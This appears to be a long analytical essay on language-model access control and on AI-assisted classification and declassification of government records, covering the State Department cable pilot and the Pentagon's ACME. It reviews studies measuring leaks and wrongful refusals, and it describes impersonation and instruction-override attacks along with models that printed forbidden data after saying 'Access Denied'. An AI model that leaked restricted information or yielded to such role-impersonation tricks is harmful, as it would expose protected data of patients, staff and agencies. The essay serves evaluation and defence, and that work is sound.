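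Fine-tuning is meant to build the access rules into the model. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) make four training examples from a question, its answer and the most junior role allowed to have that answer. That role and its immediate superior get the answer, while a subordinate and someone whose role doesn't exist in the organisation get a refusal. After training on 6,000 such examples, the models that wrote full answers still responded to 24–34% of forbidden requests and refused 17–23% of permitted ones. Models trained only to classify requests as allowed or forbidden wrongly refused fewer (5–12%) but granted a similar share of forbidden requests (20–31%). The test was probably harder than a real office, because its designers assigned general questions from an existing collection to roles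 by grouping similar texts, so the boundaries between roles followed no policy a person would recognise.

Klisura and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning, as long as the databases resembled those used in training. Their best model, Mistral-7B, caught 93% of forbidden requests on the Spider collection, and 94% of its refusals were justified. On BIRD, which it hadn't trained on, it caught 81%, and only 56% of its refusals were justified. An organisation whose files and rules keep changing should expect results closer to those on BIRD.

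Longer permissions also led to more errors. On BIRD, the share of the two-step system's refusals that were wrongful rose from 14% with permissions of about 2,700 characters to 47% with about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of requests wrongly permitted rose from 5.5% to 33%. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the system caught 97% of forbidden requests under the long permissions, so the rise in leaks is less certain than the rise in wrongful refusals. Some smaller models wrote "Access Denied" and then printed the forbidden query anyway.

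The models in these studies are also old, but a more lasting limitation is that guarding a salary table or a database doesn't require a language model. Klisura and colleagues marked the answers with an ordinary program that compared each query with the user's permissions, and the same kind of program could enforce those permissions. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary database controls could protect their employee records, but argue that a model which fails on tidy tables will do worse on prose, which seems right. The case for training has to rest on prose, because no simple program can determine what each sentence reveals.

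### Keys and steering

SudoLM, as Fazlija and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes a model to give sensitive answers only when a secret key appears in the operator's part of the prompt. This suits knowledge the model has already learned, which a document filter can't block. But it distinguishes only two groups of users, those with the key and those without, and an operator would have to guard the key like any other password.

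Other methods act on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Unlike parameters, activations are different for every input. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces distinguishable patterns of activation under different permissions. Their method, AAAC, uses sample questions to compute an average pattern, or anchor, for each class of permission. When a user asks something, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's class. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software replaces the activation *h* at certain layers of the model with

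*h* + α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *h*),

where *c*ₚ is the anchor for the user's own class, the *c*ⱼ are the anchors for classes the user lacks, and α and β set the strength of the pull and the push. The model's parameters don't change, and a new class of user needs only a new anchor. Zhang and colleagues set the lower threshold so that about 5% of legitimate questions exceed it, which means that some entitled users will have their answers altered.

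*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, trains the adjustment instead of computing it from averages. The researchers compared activations with and without a statement of the user's permissions and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small correction for each permission and applies it only within a limited set of these directions, which should leave the rest of the model's behaviour largely intact.

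The test of PERMIT used about 16,000 medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents from a hospital setting, with four levels of permission for each kind of job. When the rules were only in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B leaked restricted information in 9.0% of answers and Qwen2.5-7B in 42.2%. PERMIT cut these rates to 0.0% and 2.5% while losing little permitted information. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately the answers gave what the user was allowed to know, Llama scored 0.83 with and without PERMIT, and Qwen rose from 0.54 to 0.80. An older steering method, ControlNet, reduced Llama's leaks to 1.0% but lowered its score to 0.62. PERMIT also removed permitted information when its steering was too strong, and it left some leaks when the steering was too weak.

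The results for AAAC are weaker evidence, though they look just as good. Zhang and colleagues counted restricted terms in the answers, so their test could miss paraphrases, and even models with no rules had violation rates of only 2.5–4.7%. AAAC reduced these to 0.5–0.9%. Its effect on impersonation was clearer. Attackers who pretended to hold another role succeeded 28–31% of the time when the rules were in the prompt, and 8–10% of the time with AAAC.

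Activations differ between permissions, which isn't very surprising because the permissions are written in the prompts. The separation shows only that the model represents the user's status. The leak rates are better evidence of whether it can identify which facts in a document that status forbids.

### Degrees of detail

Under most of these methods, the model either answers or refuses. Srivastav and colleagues propose graduated disclosure, in which everyone may ask the same question and users with more authority get more specific answers. They divided invented company records into eight layers, from public descriptions to board decisions. Interns may know the first layer, analysts the first three, managers the first six, and executives all eight. The model always sees the whole record as continuous prose, with the layers mixed together.

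They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model wrote four answers to each question. A separate model, GPT-4.1 Nano, estimated how much of each answer came from low, middle and high bands of sensitivity, counted the numbers in it, and rated its technical and strategic depth. Answers to interns scored well if they consisted mostly of public material and contained few numbers, while answers to executives lost points if they were too vague.

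The scoring also included a penalty for each forbidden fact, equal to

−3 × (0.85*c* + 0.15*m*),

where *c* is the scoring model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer revealed the fact, and *m* is 1 for an exact disclosure, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. At full confidence, an exact revenue figure therefore costs 3 points and a rounded one 2.82, so the model gains very little by blurring a secret number. When Srivastav and colleagues removed the penalty, leaks rose from 6% of answers to 31%.

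The table gives the main results as the share of answers that leaked at least one forbidden fact and the share that were correct. The clinical test used 2,114 patient records and three roles: administrative staff, support staff, and doctors and nurses.

| Method | Company: leaks | Company: correct | Clinical: leaks | Clinical: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, rules in the prompt | 46.5% | 89.6% | 58.1% | 81.3% |
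| Mistral Large 3, rules in the prompt | 28.7% | 92.5% | 27.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1, rules in the prompt | 17.9% | 96.0% | 27.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, trained for graduated disclosure | 6.3% | 96.4% | 9.7% | 94.6% |

A small model with this training leaked less than much larger models that had only instructions. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is no longer current but is much newer than the models in the earlier tests, and it still leaked in more than a quarter of its clinical answers. The training worked less well on other small models. Even after training, Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 15% of company answers and 38% of clinical ones.

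The "correct" column measures wrongful refusal only loosely. A refusal counts as correct only if the rules required one, but a vague answer counts as correct if it is consistent with the record, even when the person was entitled to the details. Another measurement suggests that the trained model wasn't simply withholding details. Its answers contained about 14 figures on average for executives and almost none for interns. The same model with instructions only gave executives about eight and interns about two.

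Results would probably be worse in a real organisation. All 65,000 questions for training, validation and testing came from 100 company records, apparently with none set aside for the test, so the model may have been tested on records it had already seen. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final results, although with a different procedure. In a check of 30 answers, its judgement differed from that of a human panel on one. That is good agreement, but a 3% error rate is quite large when the leak rate is 6%. With Mistral Small 4, a model from another company, as the judge, the gap between the trained and untrained versions was similar.

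Training also builds the policy into the model, so if an organisation creates a new role or decides that product plans are no longer secret, somebody has to revise the scoring and probably train the model again. With a filter, an administrator changes a database entry. Both tests also used nested roles, in which each role can see everything the one below it can. Need-to-know access rarely works like that, since two analysts of equal rank may have no files in common.

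### Why a low leak rate may not be enough

The 6.3% leak rate includes questions from executives, who are allowed to know everything. Executives asked a quarter of the questions, so the rate for everyone else was about 8.4%. If every question carried that risk independently, someone who asked eight questions would have an even chance of learning at least one forbidden fact. PERMIT's 0.0% rate is much better, but a test can miss rare leaks, and Sun and colleagues say their method doesn't aim to provide formal guarantees.

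Averages also depend on which questions the testers ask, and a person who wants a secret will ask different ones. Srivastav and colleagues gave their models 100 questions from an intern, combined with tricks such as claiming a promotion, asking what an executive would be told, or saying that the boss had sent the intern. The trained Qwen model leaked in at most eight cases per trick, while the same model with only instructions leaked in as many as 73. The trained Qwen model also resisted all direct attempts to override its instructions, but the Llama and Gemma models, with the same training, did not. An operator who changes the underlying model would therefore have to repeat the security tests.

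An assistant that can read every document and answer any user would need the exemption that Bell and LaPadula reserved for trusted programs, and none of these tests comes close to justifying it.

The tests also leave open the problem of refusals that reveal information. In one example from Srivastav and colleagues, an administrative staff member asks whether a patient has any test results. The trained model replies that several tests were performed but that it can't share the results. It tells support staff, who may not see test results either, that one of the tests was for a possible brain tumour. The paper presents these answers as illustrations of the method and doesn't call them leaks. In many hospitals the first might be harmless, but the second reveals something most patients would consider private. In the port example, even the first kind of answer would be a serious disclosure.

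To avoid this, the model would have to respond the same way whether or not the secret exists, which is much easier for a model that never received the secret.

A vaguer answer under graduated disclosure may also reveal too much. Suppose the assistant tells the analyst that the port will have less capacity in the spring. She might be able to work out the closing date from that, depending on what else she knows, which the model can't check. Nobody with the authority to release information has approved the sentence either, unless a classification guide already covers it.

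These systems can also reveal secrets in the model's written reasoning. Srivastav and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and Fazlija and colleagues encourage theirs to do the same. The reasoning may quote facts the user isn't allowed to see, so the software must hide it from the user, and any log that includes it must be protected as strictly as the most sensitive document the model read.

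### Training as a second layer

Supporters reply that nobody has to rely on the model alone. Fazlija and colleagues say that sensitivity awareness should complement established access controls, and Sun and colleagues describe PERMIT similarly. In this arrangement, a filter first removes whatever the user's permissions exclude, and the trained model then handles what remains.

The model could catch errors that a filter can't. If a clerk had marked the informant's report Secret by mistake, the filter would pass it to the analyst's assistant, because filters read labels. A model trained to recognise kinds of information might detect that the text came from a human source and withhold it. The same could happen when a permission is out of date. If the filter wrongly let a restricted passage through in 1% of answers, and the model leaked 8% of those passages, fewer than one answer in 1,000 would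 contain a leak.

That calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. Srivastav and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a model checked answers before the user saw them. When Qwen checked its own company answers, leaks fell only from 46.5% to 33.8%. When GPT-5.1 checked them, leaks fell to 10.4%. A second layer evidently helps more when it differs from the first, which is encouraging for combining label checks with a trained model, since the checks rely on labels and the model on the text. But both layers tested were language models. Srivastav and colleagues say they haven't tested their method together with conventional filters, and they warn that a scanner for forbidden patterns might block safe summaries.

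The reply also gives up much of the original argument. Once a filter has removed the documents, the model can't use the informant's report to tell the analyst that capacity will fall, or the company's accounts to tell the intern that there was a profit. For each secret, an organisation has to choose between protecting it by withholding it from the model and letting the model give a useful but carefully vague answer.

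A sensible compromise would let the filter enforce classification levels and use the trained model for finer distinctions within a level. The analyst's assistant would never receive Top Secret files. Among the Secret files open to her whole group, it could hold back material unrelated to her current task, which is the part of need-to-know that filters handle worst. Its mistakes would still break the rules, but they would show Secret information to someone with a Secret clearance, which usually does less damage than showing it to someone without one.

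A hospital could reasonably accept a few more leaks among its own staff in return for fewer wrongful refusals, while an intelligence agency would usually accept more refusals to prevent leaks. A leak in a hospital might let a receptionist see a diagnosis she shouldn't, but a nurse who can't find out about a drug allergy during an emergency may harm the patient.

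## The case for letting AI classify and declassify documents

Access controls depend on accurate markings. If someone marks a harmless memo Top Secret, a filter will keep it from nearly everyone who could have used it. Some officials and researchers think machines should do much of the work of marking new documents and of sensitivity review, the reading of documents before release to find what an agency must withhold. They think people mark and release documents too slowly and inconsistently.

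The easiest argument to check is that there are too many documents for people to review. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the State Department's declassification reviews, wrote in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association that the department's reviewers can process at most eight million pages a year, or a little over one terabyte. The Obama Presidential Library alone holds 250 terabytes, although the department would have to review only part of it. To meet the 25-year deadline for automatic declassification, the department already has to review more than 100,000 diplomatic cables (formal messages between Washington and its embassies) a year, and Charlston expects that number to exceed 650,000 by 2030.

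Reviewing email will be a bigger problem. State Department staff described it to a committee that advises on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records. In the transcript, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (Office of Government Information Services, 2023), the department's chief data scientist, Gio Altamirano Rayo, says that the number of classified emails doubles every two years and reached 12 million in 2018. Those emails will come due for review in 2043.

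People also apply the rules inconsistently, partly because the rules are unclear. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, complains in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* that some classification guides would allow the same document to be Unclassified or Top Secret. (AFCEA is an association for military communications.) According to Federal News Network, David Broyles, who directs research at a naval think tank, said at a Navy technology conference in 2024 that guides tend to list what needs protection without explaining why. A reader whose case isn't on the list then has to guess what the guide's author was worried about.

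People seem to classify too much when in doubt. Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee that several official reviews had reached this conclusion. In 1970, a Pentagon task force on scientific secrecy said the government could usefully cut classified technical information by perhaps 90%. That estimate is old and covers only technical information, but people still complain of overclassification.

Over-classification does harm too. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that allies fighting alongside American forces may not receive information they need if it is over-classified (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Historians wait longer for records, and the public has less evidence of what its government did.

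### The State Department's cables

The best-documented attempt to automate this work is a State Department pilot that began in October 2022. Until then, a reviewer clicked "declassify" over and over, using keyword searches to help find the risky cables. The searches were crude. A search for an acronym, for example, also found longer words containing the same letters. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the pilot, had noticed that reviewers declassified 98–99% of the 25-year-old cables they read, and he wondered why finding the rest took so much labour.

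The department used a discriminative model, which learns to sort texts into categories and doesn't generate text. It trained the model on decisions that human reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. For each cable, the model learned to predict whether the reviewers had declassified it or kept it classified. The data scientists used more than 300,000 cables for training and testing. Stein told the advisory committee that they had assumed the human decisions were perfect, and acknowledged that this assumption was a risk because nothing is perfect.

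The model gives each new cable a score between 0 and 1. A cable that scores below 0.1 can probably be released, and one that scores above 0.9 should probably stay classified. A human reviews anything in between. The two cut-offs are a policy choice. An agency that wants fewer mistakes can move them further apart, but its staff will then have more cables to read.

The team tested the model on about 78,000 cables from 1997, which people had reviewed independently. At first the model's decisions matched the reviewers' only 50–60% of the time. Some of the strange results came from badly structured data rather than the cables' content. By January 2023 the match rate had reached about 96%, and Altamirano Rayo said the method could reduce manual review by up to 63%.

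The department then used the model in its actual review of cables from 1998. Reviewers first read a sample by hand, and the data scientists retrained the model on it, because the 1998 cables covered new subjects and the sensitivity of some subjects had changed by 2023. The model then sorted all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It recommended 72,891 for release (60%) and 1,427 for continued classification (1%), and left 47,218 undecided (39%).

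People still read every undecided cable and every cable the model wanted to keep classified, along with a random sample of those it wanted to release. Before the department puts cables online, staff also check them for personal information and other legally protected material. But apart from the sample, it seems nobody checks the cables in the release group for national security secrets. Charlston acknowledges that the department gave up some direct human oversight, which he presents as a reasonable risk.

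The tool cost about $400,000 to develop and train, according to Federal News Network, and Stein called that a large saving compared with hiring more reviewers. Charlston said the tool reduced labour by more than 60%, even counting the data scientists' time. By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume left for people to review by 80%, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The public has also benefited, because the department has posted cables that nobody had requested, including an account of Madeleine Albright's 1997 meeting with Nelson Mandela.

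Cables are unusually easy for a model to review because they share a format, have subject tags and come with years of past decisions to learn from. Stein expected the model to fail on an email with two or three kinds of attachment. The model was also poor at recognising when a cable contained another agency's secrets, which that agency has to review, because it had few examples to learn from. It sorts whole cables, so it can't black out one sensitive paragraph and release the rest. The pilot is good evidence that a machine can speed up one narrow kind of review, but it doesn't show that the same method would work on a typical office's files.

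### What the 97% measures

In October 2023 Stein said the model was 97% as accurate as humans at deciding whether to declassify a record. He had earlier said 97–99%, and the figure from the original test was 96%. All three figures appear to measure how often the model reached the same decision as the department's reviewers.

Agreeing with the reviewers doesn't make the model right. If a reviewer needlessly kept a cable classified, a model that corrects the mistake is marked wrong, so a model that made better decisions than the reviewers it learned from would score lower than one that copied them. Some of the disagreements may also not be the model's fault, and Stein said that a few came from poor data.

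Some evidence suggests that the human decisions are unreliable. An inter-agency panel overrules agencies' declassification decisions 70% of the time, according to the National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023), and agencies release more information in about a third of appeals over public requests. The Archive is a group of historians who regularly request government records. People mostly appeal decisions that look wrong to them, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to all decisions. The figures also show only cases where agencies withheld too much, because nobody appeals when an agency releases too much.

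An agency could train its model on decisions that were upheld on appeal, or at least correct those that were overturned. At the advisory committee's meeting, Lauren Harper of the National Security Archive asked whether a related pilot for public requests did this. Stein said the pilot didn't yet, but called it a great idea.

A more basic problem with the 97% is that the department declassifies 98–99% of these cables anyway. A program that released every cable without reading it would agree with the reviewers more often than the model does, but it would be useless, because the purpose of the review is to find the other 1–2%.

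### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100,000 records, of which 2,000 must stay closed. A classifier is right about 97% of the records that must stay closed and 97% of those that may be opened. These are the results:

| | Classifier flags the record | Classifier releases the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay closed | 1,940 | 60 | 2,000 |
| May be opened | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
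| Total | 4,880 | 95,120 | 100,000 |

The classifier releases 60 records that should have stayed closed and holds back 2,940 that the public could have read. It is right 97% of the time, compared with 98% if every record were released. About 60% of its 4,880 flags are wrong because 3% of the 98,000 harmless records is more than 97% of the 2,000 sensitive ones.

Researchers use other measures to avoid this trap. *Recall* is the share of the sensitive records that the classifier finds:

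recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 1,940 / 2,000 = 97%.

*Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 1,940 / 4,880 ≈ 40%.

Low recall means leaks, and low precision means needless secrecy or extra work for whoever checks the flags. *F1* combines the two in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.56.

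F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart, so a classifier can't get a high score by doing well on only one. If it released everything, its recall would be zero, and its F1 would be zero by convention because its precision would be undefined.

The example can also support the case for automation. If people check every flag, they read 4,880 records instead of 100,000 and find all but 60 of the sensitive ones. That might be an excellent trade-off for an agency that would otherwise leave most of the records unread for years, depending on what the 60 missed records contain. A frank remark about a Bulgarian political party in 1997 probably matters very little today, but the name of a living informant could get someone killed. None of these measures reflects that difference, because they count every record equally.

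Checking a random sample of the released records won't reliably catch the 60 mistakes. A sample of 1,000 from the 95,120 records has a 53% chance of containing none of them. Finding no mistakes in a sample can show that they are rare without ruling them out.

### Applying the measures to the cables

Charlston gives two figures for the 1997 cables that are more informative than the 97%. The software was correct in 99.29% of its decisions to declassify but only 81.43% of its decisions to keep cables classified. He describes the lower figure as deliberate overprotection. His description makes most sense if both figures are precisions, meaning that people had also declassified 99.29% of the cables the software recommended for release.

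On that reading, reviewers would have withheld 0.71% of the cables in the release group, compared with the 1–2% of cables they withhold overall. The release group therefore contained a smaller share of such cables than a random selection would have, but the improvement is smaller than a reader might infer from the 99.29% figure.

If the same rate held for the 72,891 cables from 1998 that the software recommended for release, a reviewer would have kept about 520 of them closed. At the top of Stein's range, reviewers would have withheld 2% of that year's cables, or about 2,430, so more than a fifth of those would have gone into the release group. This estimate is rough because the department had retrained the model by then, and some of the 520 would be data errors or cables that people are too cautious about. But it suggests that recall, which the department's published figures don't include,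 was well below 97%.

Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland who supports the project, raised a similar worry at the committee's meeting. He said that even a system that is 98% accurate will make 20,000 mistakes in a million documents, and one of them could end up in the *Washington Post*. Stein answered that people make mistakes too, and asked whether the department should release nothing.

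Stein has a point. The alternative to the software is a person who has to get through 100,000 cables a year, and neither he nor Charlston gives an error rate for those people. They may miss just as much. The department could find out by asking experienced reviewers to reread a few thousand cables without seeing the earlier decision or the model's score, and then comparing both with the new decisions. The sample would need to include plenty of cables that a reviewer or the model had flagged, or it would contain too few secrets to learn from. So far, the pilot has shown that the software saves a lot of labour and mostly agrees with the reviewers, but not whether it protects secrets as well as they do.

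### Tests on other documents

The cable model makes a yes-or-no decision about old documents. Choosing a classification level is harder, and researchers have mostly tested it on old government records whose original levels are now public.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton tested models on declassified American documents from the National Security Archive's digital collection. Their best model was DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than a modern chatbot that researchers often train to sort texts. It reached a macro F1 of 0.75, a score that averages the F1 for each level, so a rare level such as Top Secret counts as much as a common one. The model correctly identified just over 70% of Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower marking.

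That would be an alarming result in a working system. The older methods Gelbard and Hamilton tested had similar overall accuracy but found even fewer of the Top Secret documents. They warn that they had little training data and that the human markings are uncertain. They suggest letting future models consult the classification guides, which seems sensible, since a human classifier would be expected to use them.

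Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, got much better results from an extended version of the same kind of model. They first removed the security markings from the text, because otherwise a model can score well by finding the word "SECRET" at the top of the page. Their model chose the right level for 96% of 9,005 diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, and for 92% of 24,706 declassified documents from the State Department's official history of American foreign relations. Its macro F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.91. They also trained three fairly small general-purpose language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for the task. None got more than 64% right, but this is weak evidence of what the largest models could do.

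The results vary a lot from one collection to another. Sariçiçek and Dener also describe an earlier study of more than 30,000 historical NATO documents in which the best method was 80% accurate. An agency couldn't safely assume that a method would be as accurate on its own files as it was on any of these archives.

All these studies also have the weakness that the "right" answer is the level an official originally chose. If officials classified too much, a model with a perfect score does too, only faster and more consistently. This is a problem for people who see automation as a cure for over-classification. The State Department's pilot partly avoids it because its model learned from later decisions about what still needed protection. To reduce over-classification in new documents, somebody would have to correct the training examples first, or write better guides for the model to follow.

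### Opinions, recommendations and other sensitive text

Much of what agencies withhold isn't classified. Under the deliberative process privilege, American agencies may withhold internal advice and opinions that preceded a decision. British and Dutch law have similar exemptions. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested whether a language model could find such passages in 4,502 sentences from the files of two Clinton White House officials. Experts had marked 29% of the sentences as deliberative, including a suggestion that the president could announce an expansion of AmeriCorps, a national service programme. A sentence reporting how many prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly doesn't count, because it only states a fact.

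Larooij and Graus wanted a model that an agency could run on its own hardware, since the law or political caution often rules out sending unreviewed documents to an outside company. They chose Qwen3.5 9B, which fits on a single graphics card. With a plain question, it found only 46% of the deliberative sentences. When they told it to reason in steps and showed it examples it had previously got wrong, recall rose to 80%, with a precision of 54% and an F1 of 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, did about as well with the plain question (81% recall and 55% precision).

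At those rates, the local model would miss about 260 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences, and nearly half of its flags would be wrong. It could point a reviewer to passages to check, but it couldn't replace the reviewer. Baron told the advisory committee that machine learning was about 70% accurate in his own research on the same privilege.

The study also shows why the choice of measure matters. BERT, an older model that other researchers had trained for the task, had a better F1 (0.72) but found fewer of the sensitive sentences (71%). Larooij and Graus prefer the model with higher recall because releasing something sensitive usually does more damage than suggesting an unnecessary redaction. That is reasonable if a person checks the suggestions, but without that check, a model with low precision will black out a lot of text that the public has a right to read.

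Recall fell below 50% when a second copy of Qwen criticised the first copy's predictions and a third settled disagreements. When the third copy sided with the critic, the two wrongly cleared 476 deliberative sentences and correctly added only 129 that the first copy had missed.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports much higher scores for TorchSight, a program that also runs locally. It sorts documents into seven categories, including medical, financial, confidential and safe. Dobrovolskyi, an independent researcher, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on 78,358 examples, nearly 60% of which GPT-4 had written. On 1,000 artificial test documents, the best version was 95.0% accurate, compared with 86.3% for the same model without fine-tuning and 75–80% for four commercial models from 2025. It wrongly flagged 2% of safe documents,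 while the commercial models flagged 22–63%. The commercial models had no special training for his categories, and newer ones might do better.

TorchSight correctly identified all 100 confidential documents in that test, but they were all artificial. It was 93.8% accurate in a second test on 500 documents from public collections, but none of those were confidential, because real classified documents are unpublished. TorchSight's single "confidential" category ranges from internal business papers to weapons systems, so the first test doesn't show that it can tell Secret from Top Secret. The best-scoring version was right less than half the time when it had to choose among 51 narrower types.

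The State Department could usefully copy Dobrovolskyi's check of the test labels, in which two people relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels or the program's answers. TorchSight's answer had differed from the original label on 25 documents, and the reviewers concluded that the label was wrong on 15 of them. After the reviewers corrected the labels and dropped five ambiguous documents, TorchSight's accuracy on this sample was 90.8%. So when a model's answer differs from a label, the label is sometimes wrong, which supports Stein's defence of the cable model. It also means that agreement with unchecked labels doesn't prove a model is accurate.

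### The Pentagon's ACME pilot

The Pentagon now wants AI to help with classification as well as declassification. In the memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. He blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications, for data that different systems and offices can't share, and for eroding public trust by delaying the release of information.

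The Air Force had made a similar case in August, when it asked companies for ideas. According to Lawrence, its notice said that hundreds of officials with original classification authority were using archaic programs, which led to outdated documents, many errors and frequent over-classification. The notice also mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and called the manual process "incompatible" with the volume and speed of modern information.

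Feinberg made the secretary of the Air Force responsible for a small pilot deployment within 180 days, by early April 2027. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the work and must issue supporting policies, ExecutiveGov reports. If the pilot meets its goals, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions.

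That phrase could mean either that ACME is a register of decisions officials have made, which people and software would consult when they mark documents, or that ACME makes the decisions itself.

In the naval port example, a register would have no entry for the assistant's conclusion about the fleet, so the analyst would have to send it to someone with authority to classify it. An AI system that made classification decisions would assign the level itself.

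The evidence mostly supports the first reading. A reference for decisions normally records what somebody has decided. The Air Force's complaints about outdated documents and old programs also describe problems a good register would solve. Beauchamp called for something like this in 2025, before the pilot. He wanted to put the paper guides into a database that would state when each fact is Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. He said staff were starting to use an AI program called Battering Ram to digitise the guides. He didn't mention ACME, so the two projects may not be connected.

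But ACME is probably meant to be more than a register. The memo calls the first deployment an "automated security classification capability", and the August notice was a request to replace a "manual, human-intensive" process. Most likely, officials would make the original decisions, ACME would store them, and its tools would apply them to new documents. That last step would be derivative classification. The parts of the memo that Lawrence and ExecutiveGov quote neither give software the power to make original decisions nor rule it out. The Pentagon didn't immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use.

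The accuracy studies are also better evidence for the more modest plan. They all measure how well a model reproduces decisions people have already made about similar material. An original decision has no earlier answer to compare with the model's. An official would have to judge what damage disclosure could do, and none of the studies tested that.

Wallin supports the pilot's aims. He told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions, and that most information isn't so sensitive that a wrong marking would matter much. But he had several reservations. Software could misclassify documents faster than people do, and people might not notice until the information had been shared. Allies who receive more information may have weaker security, giving an adversary another way to get it. An adversary could also piece together a secret from many harmless releases, a danger that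 grows as releases speed up. He also questioned whether the pilot was long enough.

The project was in the news again on 24 November, in Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any results, or to have said what goals ACME must meet before it becomes the authoritative reference. The choice of goals matters a great deal, given how little the State Department's 97% turned out to mean. A target for overall accuracy would be easy to reach if most documents belong at one level. Separate recall figures for Secret and Top Secret documents would be much more informative, as long as experts had checked the answers independently.

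Even a simple register could spread errors if AI builds it from the old guides. An analyst who misreads a guide marks one document wrongly, and a colleague with a copy of the same guide may catch the mistake. If a program misreads the guide while converting it into database entries, every document that relies on the wrong entry will be marked wrongly, and colleagues who look up the correct level will find the same error in the department's only authoritative source.

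## The case for reserving the decision to an authorised person

Even a program that marked every document correctly would have no legal power to classify one. Some people think only officials with that power should make the decision, however good the software becomes. They accept software that searches, sorts and suggests markings. But a classification marking restricts other people, since anyone who shows a Secret document to the wrong person may be punished, and the public may wait 25 years to read it. On this view, whoever imposes these limits must have the authority to do so and be accountable for the result.

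A high accuracy score supplies neither. A law student who could predict a judge's rulings 99% of the time still couldn't sentence anyone.

### What the order expects of a classifier

The legal argument draws on the executive order behind the American rules, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009). The order attaches duties to the power to classify, and most of them depend on the holder being a person who can explain a decision and be punished for a bad one. Agency heads must delegate the power to as few people as possible, make sure each of them has a continuing need for it, and report their names or positions to ISOO. Officials who fail to classify information properly can face sanctions. An agency can't discipline a program in this way, though it can retrain or replace a faulty one.

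Each original classification must carry a reason. A language model could easily write one, but that reason may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the marking. Officials can give false reasons too, but someone can question them about it later.

Agencies must also protect people from retribution when they formally challenge a marking, offer them a review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them about their right to appeal to the inter-agency panel. This process works best when there is a decision to dispute. If a memo is Secret because a model gave it a score of 0.93, the challenger can't dispute the reasoning behind the score, and the official who hears the challenge may be the first person to consider whether the memo should be Secret.

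The rule that doubt favours the lower level does not settle the case for human decisions, although supporters sometimes treat doubt as something only a person can have. A programmer could easily tell software to choose the lower level whenever two scores are close. However, close scores mean that the document resembles both Secret and Confidential documents from the past, whereas the order is concerned with doubt about what would happen if this document got out.

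The order requires very senior officials to be personally involved in some decisions. An agency that wants to reclassify a document it has properly released needs its head's written approval, document by document. If someone has already requested an unreleased document under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may classify it only with the participation, or under the direction, of its head, deputy head or senior classification official. In exceptional cases, information still meets the standard for classification but the public interest in releasing it may outweigh the need to protect it. The agency head or senior official decides those cases "as an exercise of discretion". A model has no right answer to predict in such cases, since two conscientious officials could lawfully decide the same case differently.

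However, the order doesn't require a human judgment about every document. The automatic declassification of 25-year-old records applies "whether or not the records have been reviewed".

Supporters can answer that the president adopted this rule openly, that anyone can work out its effect from the date on a record, and that agency heads can exempt specific information beforehand. An official who approves a classifier, by contrast, doesn't know which documents it will release. This answer seems good for a complex model but weaker for simple software, such as a program that releases every file in a series an official has already judged harmless. The most defensible version of the view therefore lets an authorised person either decide each case or adopt a rule whose results they can foresee.

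A president could also rewrite the order to let software classify documents. The legal argument just describes the current rules, so only the argument about accountability gives a president a reason to keep them.

### The ARLIS position

Researchers who build declassification tools have reached a similar conclusion. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), at the University of Maryland, has worked with the Pentagon on modernising declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) reports that Michael Brundage of ARLIS and J.D. Smith of the Pentagon told a public meeting in June 2024 that declassification is human-centric and must remain so. The slides for this Department of Defense presentation add that technology "will never supplant humans,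 but could augment them". A disclaimer states that these are ARLIS's views and not government policy.

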